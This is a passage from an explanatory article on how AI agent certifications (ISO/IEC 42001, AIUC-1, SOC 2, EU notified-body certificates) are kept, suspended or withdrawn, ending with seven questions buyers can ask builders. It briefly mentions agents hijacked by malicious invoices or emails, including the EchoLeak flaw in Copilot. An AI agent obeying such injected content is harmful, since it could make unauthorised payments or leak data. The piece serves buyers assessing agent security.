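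Whether the certificate stays valid depends on the scheme. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 can audit a company at short notice after a complaint. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, they must suspend a certificate if the company's management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the company refuses its surveillance audits. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. A single invoice that hijacks an agent would rarely lead to suspension, because a builder can follow the standard and still sell an agent that is easy to hijack.

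AIUC-1's July 2026 requirements contain no rule on suspending or withdrawing a certificate. According to Fieldguide, the standard requires technical retests every quarter and recertification every year, so a builder that skipped a round would presumably lose its certificate. The consequences of a poor result are less clear. The standard requires repair deadlines based on severity but sets no maximum, and it doesn't require the builder to stop automatic payments in the meantime.

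A SOC 2 report covers a past date or period, so it cannot be suspended. The next report should disclose a serious incident that resulted from a failed control, but that report could be a year away.

The few agents that need a certificate from an EU notified body face firmer rules. These certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III, and extending one requires a reassessment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it by the deadline, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

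There appears to be no public record of AIUC suspending or withdrawing a certificate, or of how it responded to a flaw in a certified agent. This is only weak evidence that the agents are secure, because the standard dates only from July 2025 and a builder can fix a flaw on its own servers without announcing it.

The closest case involves a different kind of certificate. In 2025, Microsoft obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, the same year. The certificate does not seem to have been suspended. It was for Microsoft's management of AI, and Microsoft did accept the report, repair the flaw and publish an advisory. The certificate was not evidence that Copilot could withstand a hostile email.

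### Questions for the buyer

A buyer can find out whether a certificate covers the agent now running by asking the builder:

1. Which model version, instructions, tools, document sources and payment limits did the assessor examine, and which are in use today? Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses.
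2. What has changed since the assessment, who approved each change, and what did they retest?
3. Can the model developer replace or alter the model without the builder's agreement, and how much notice does it give?
4. What did the latest quarterly test find? Zeltser advises asking for this because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The answer should include the version tested, the number of different attacks, how many were new, and how many succeeded. BlackLine announced its certificate in November 2026, as Bramwell reported, so a customer signing in April 2027 could expect at least one retest.
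5. Which settings can the buyer change without leaving the certificate's scope?
6. Has the agent had an incident or a poor test result since certification, and did the builder tell the certifier?
7. What would lead the certifier to suspend the certificate, and how many days would the builder have to tell its customers?
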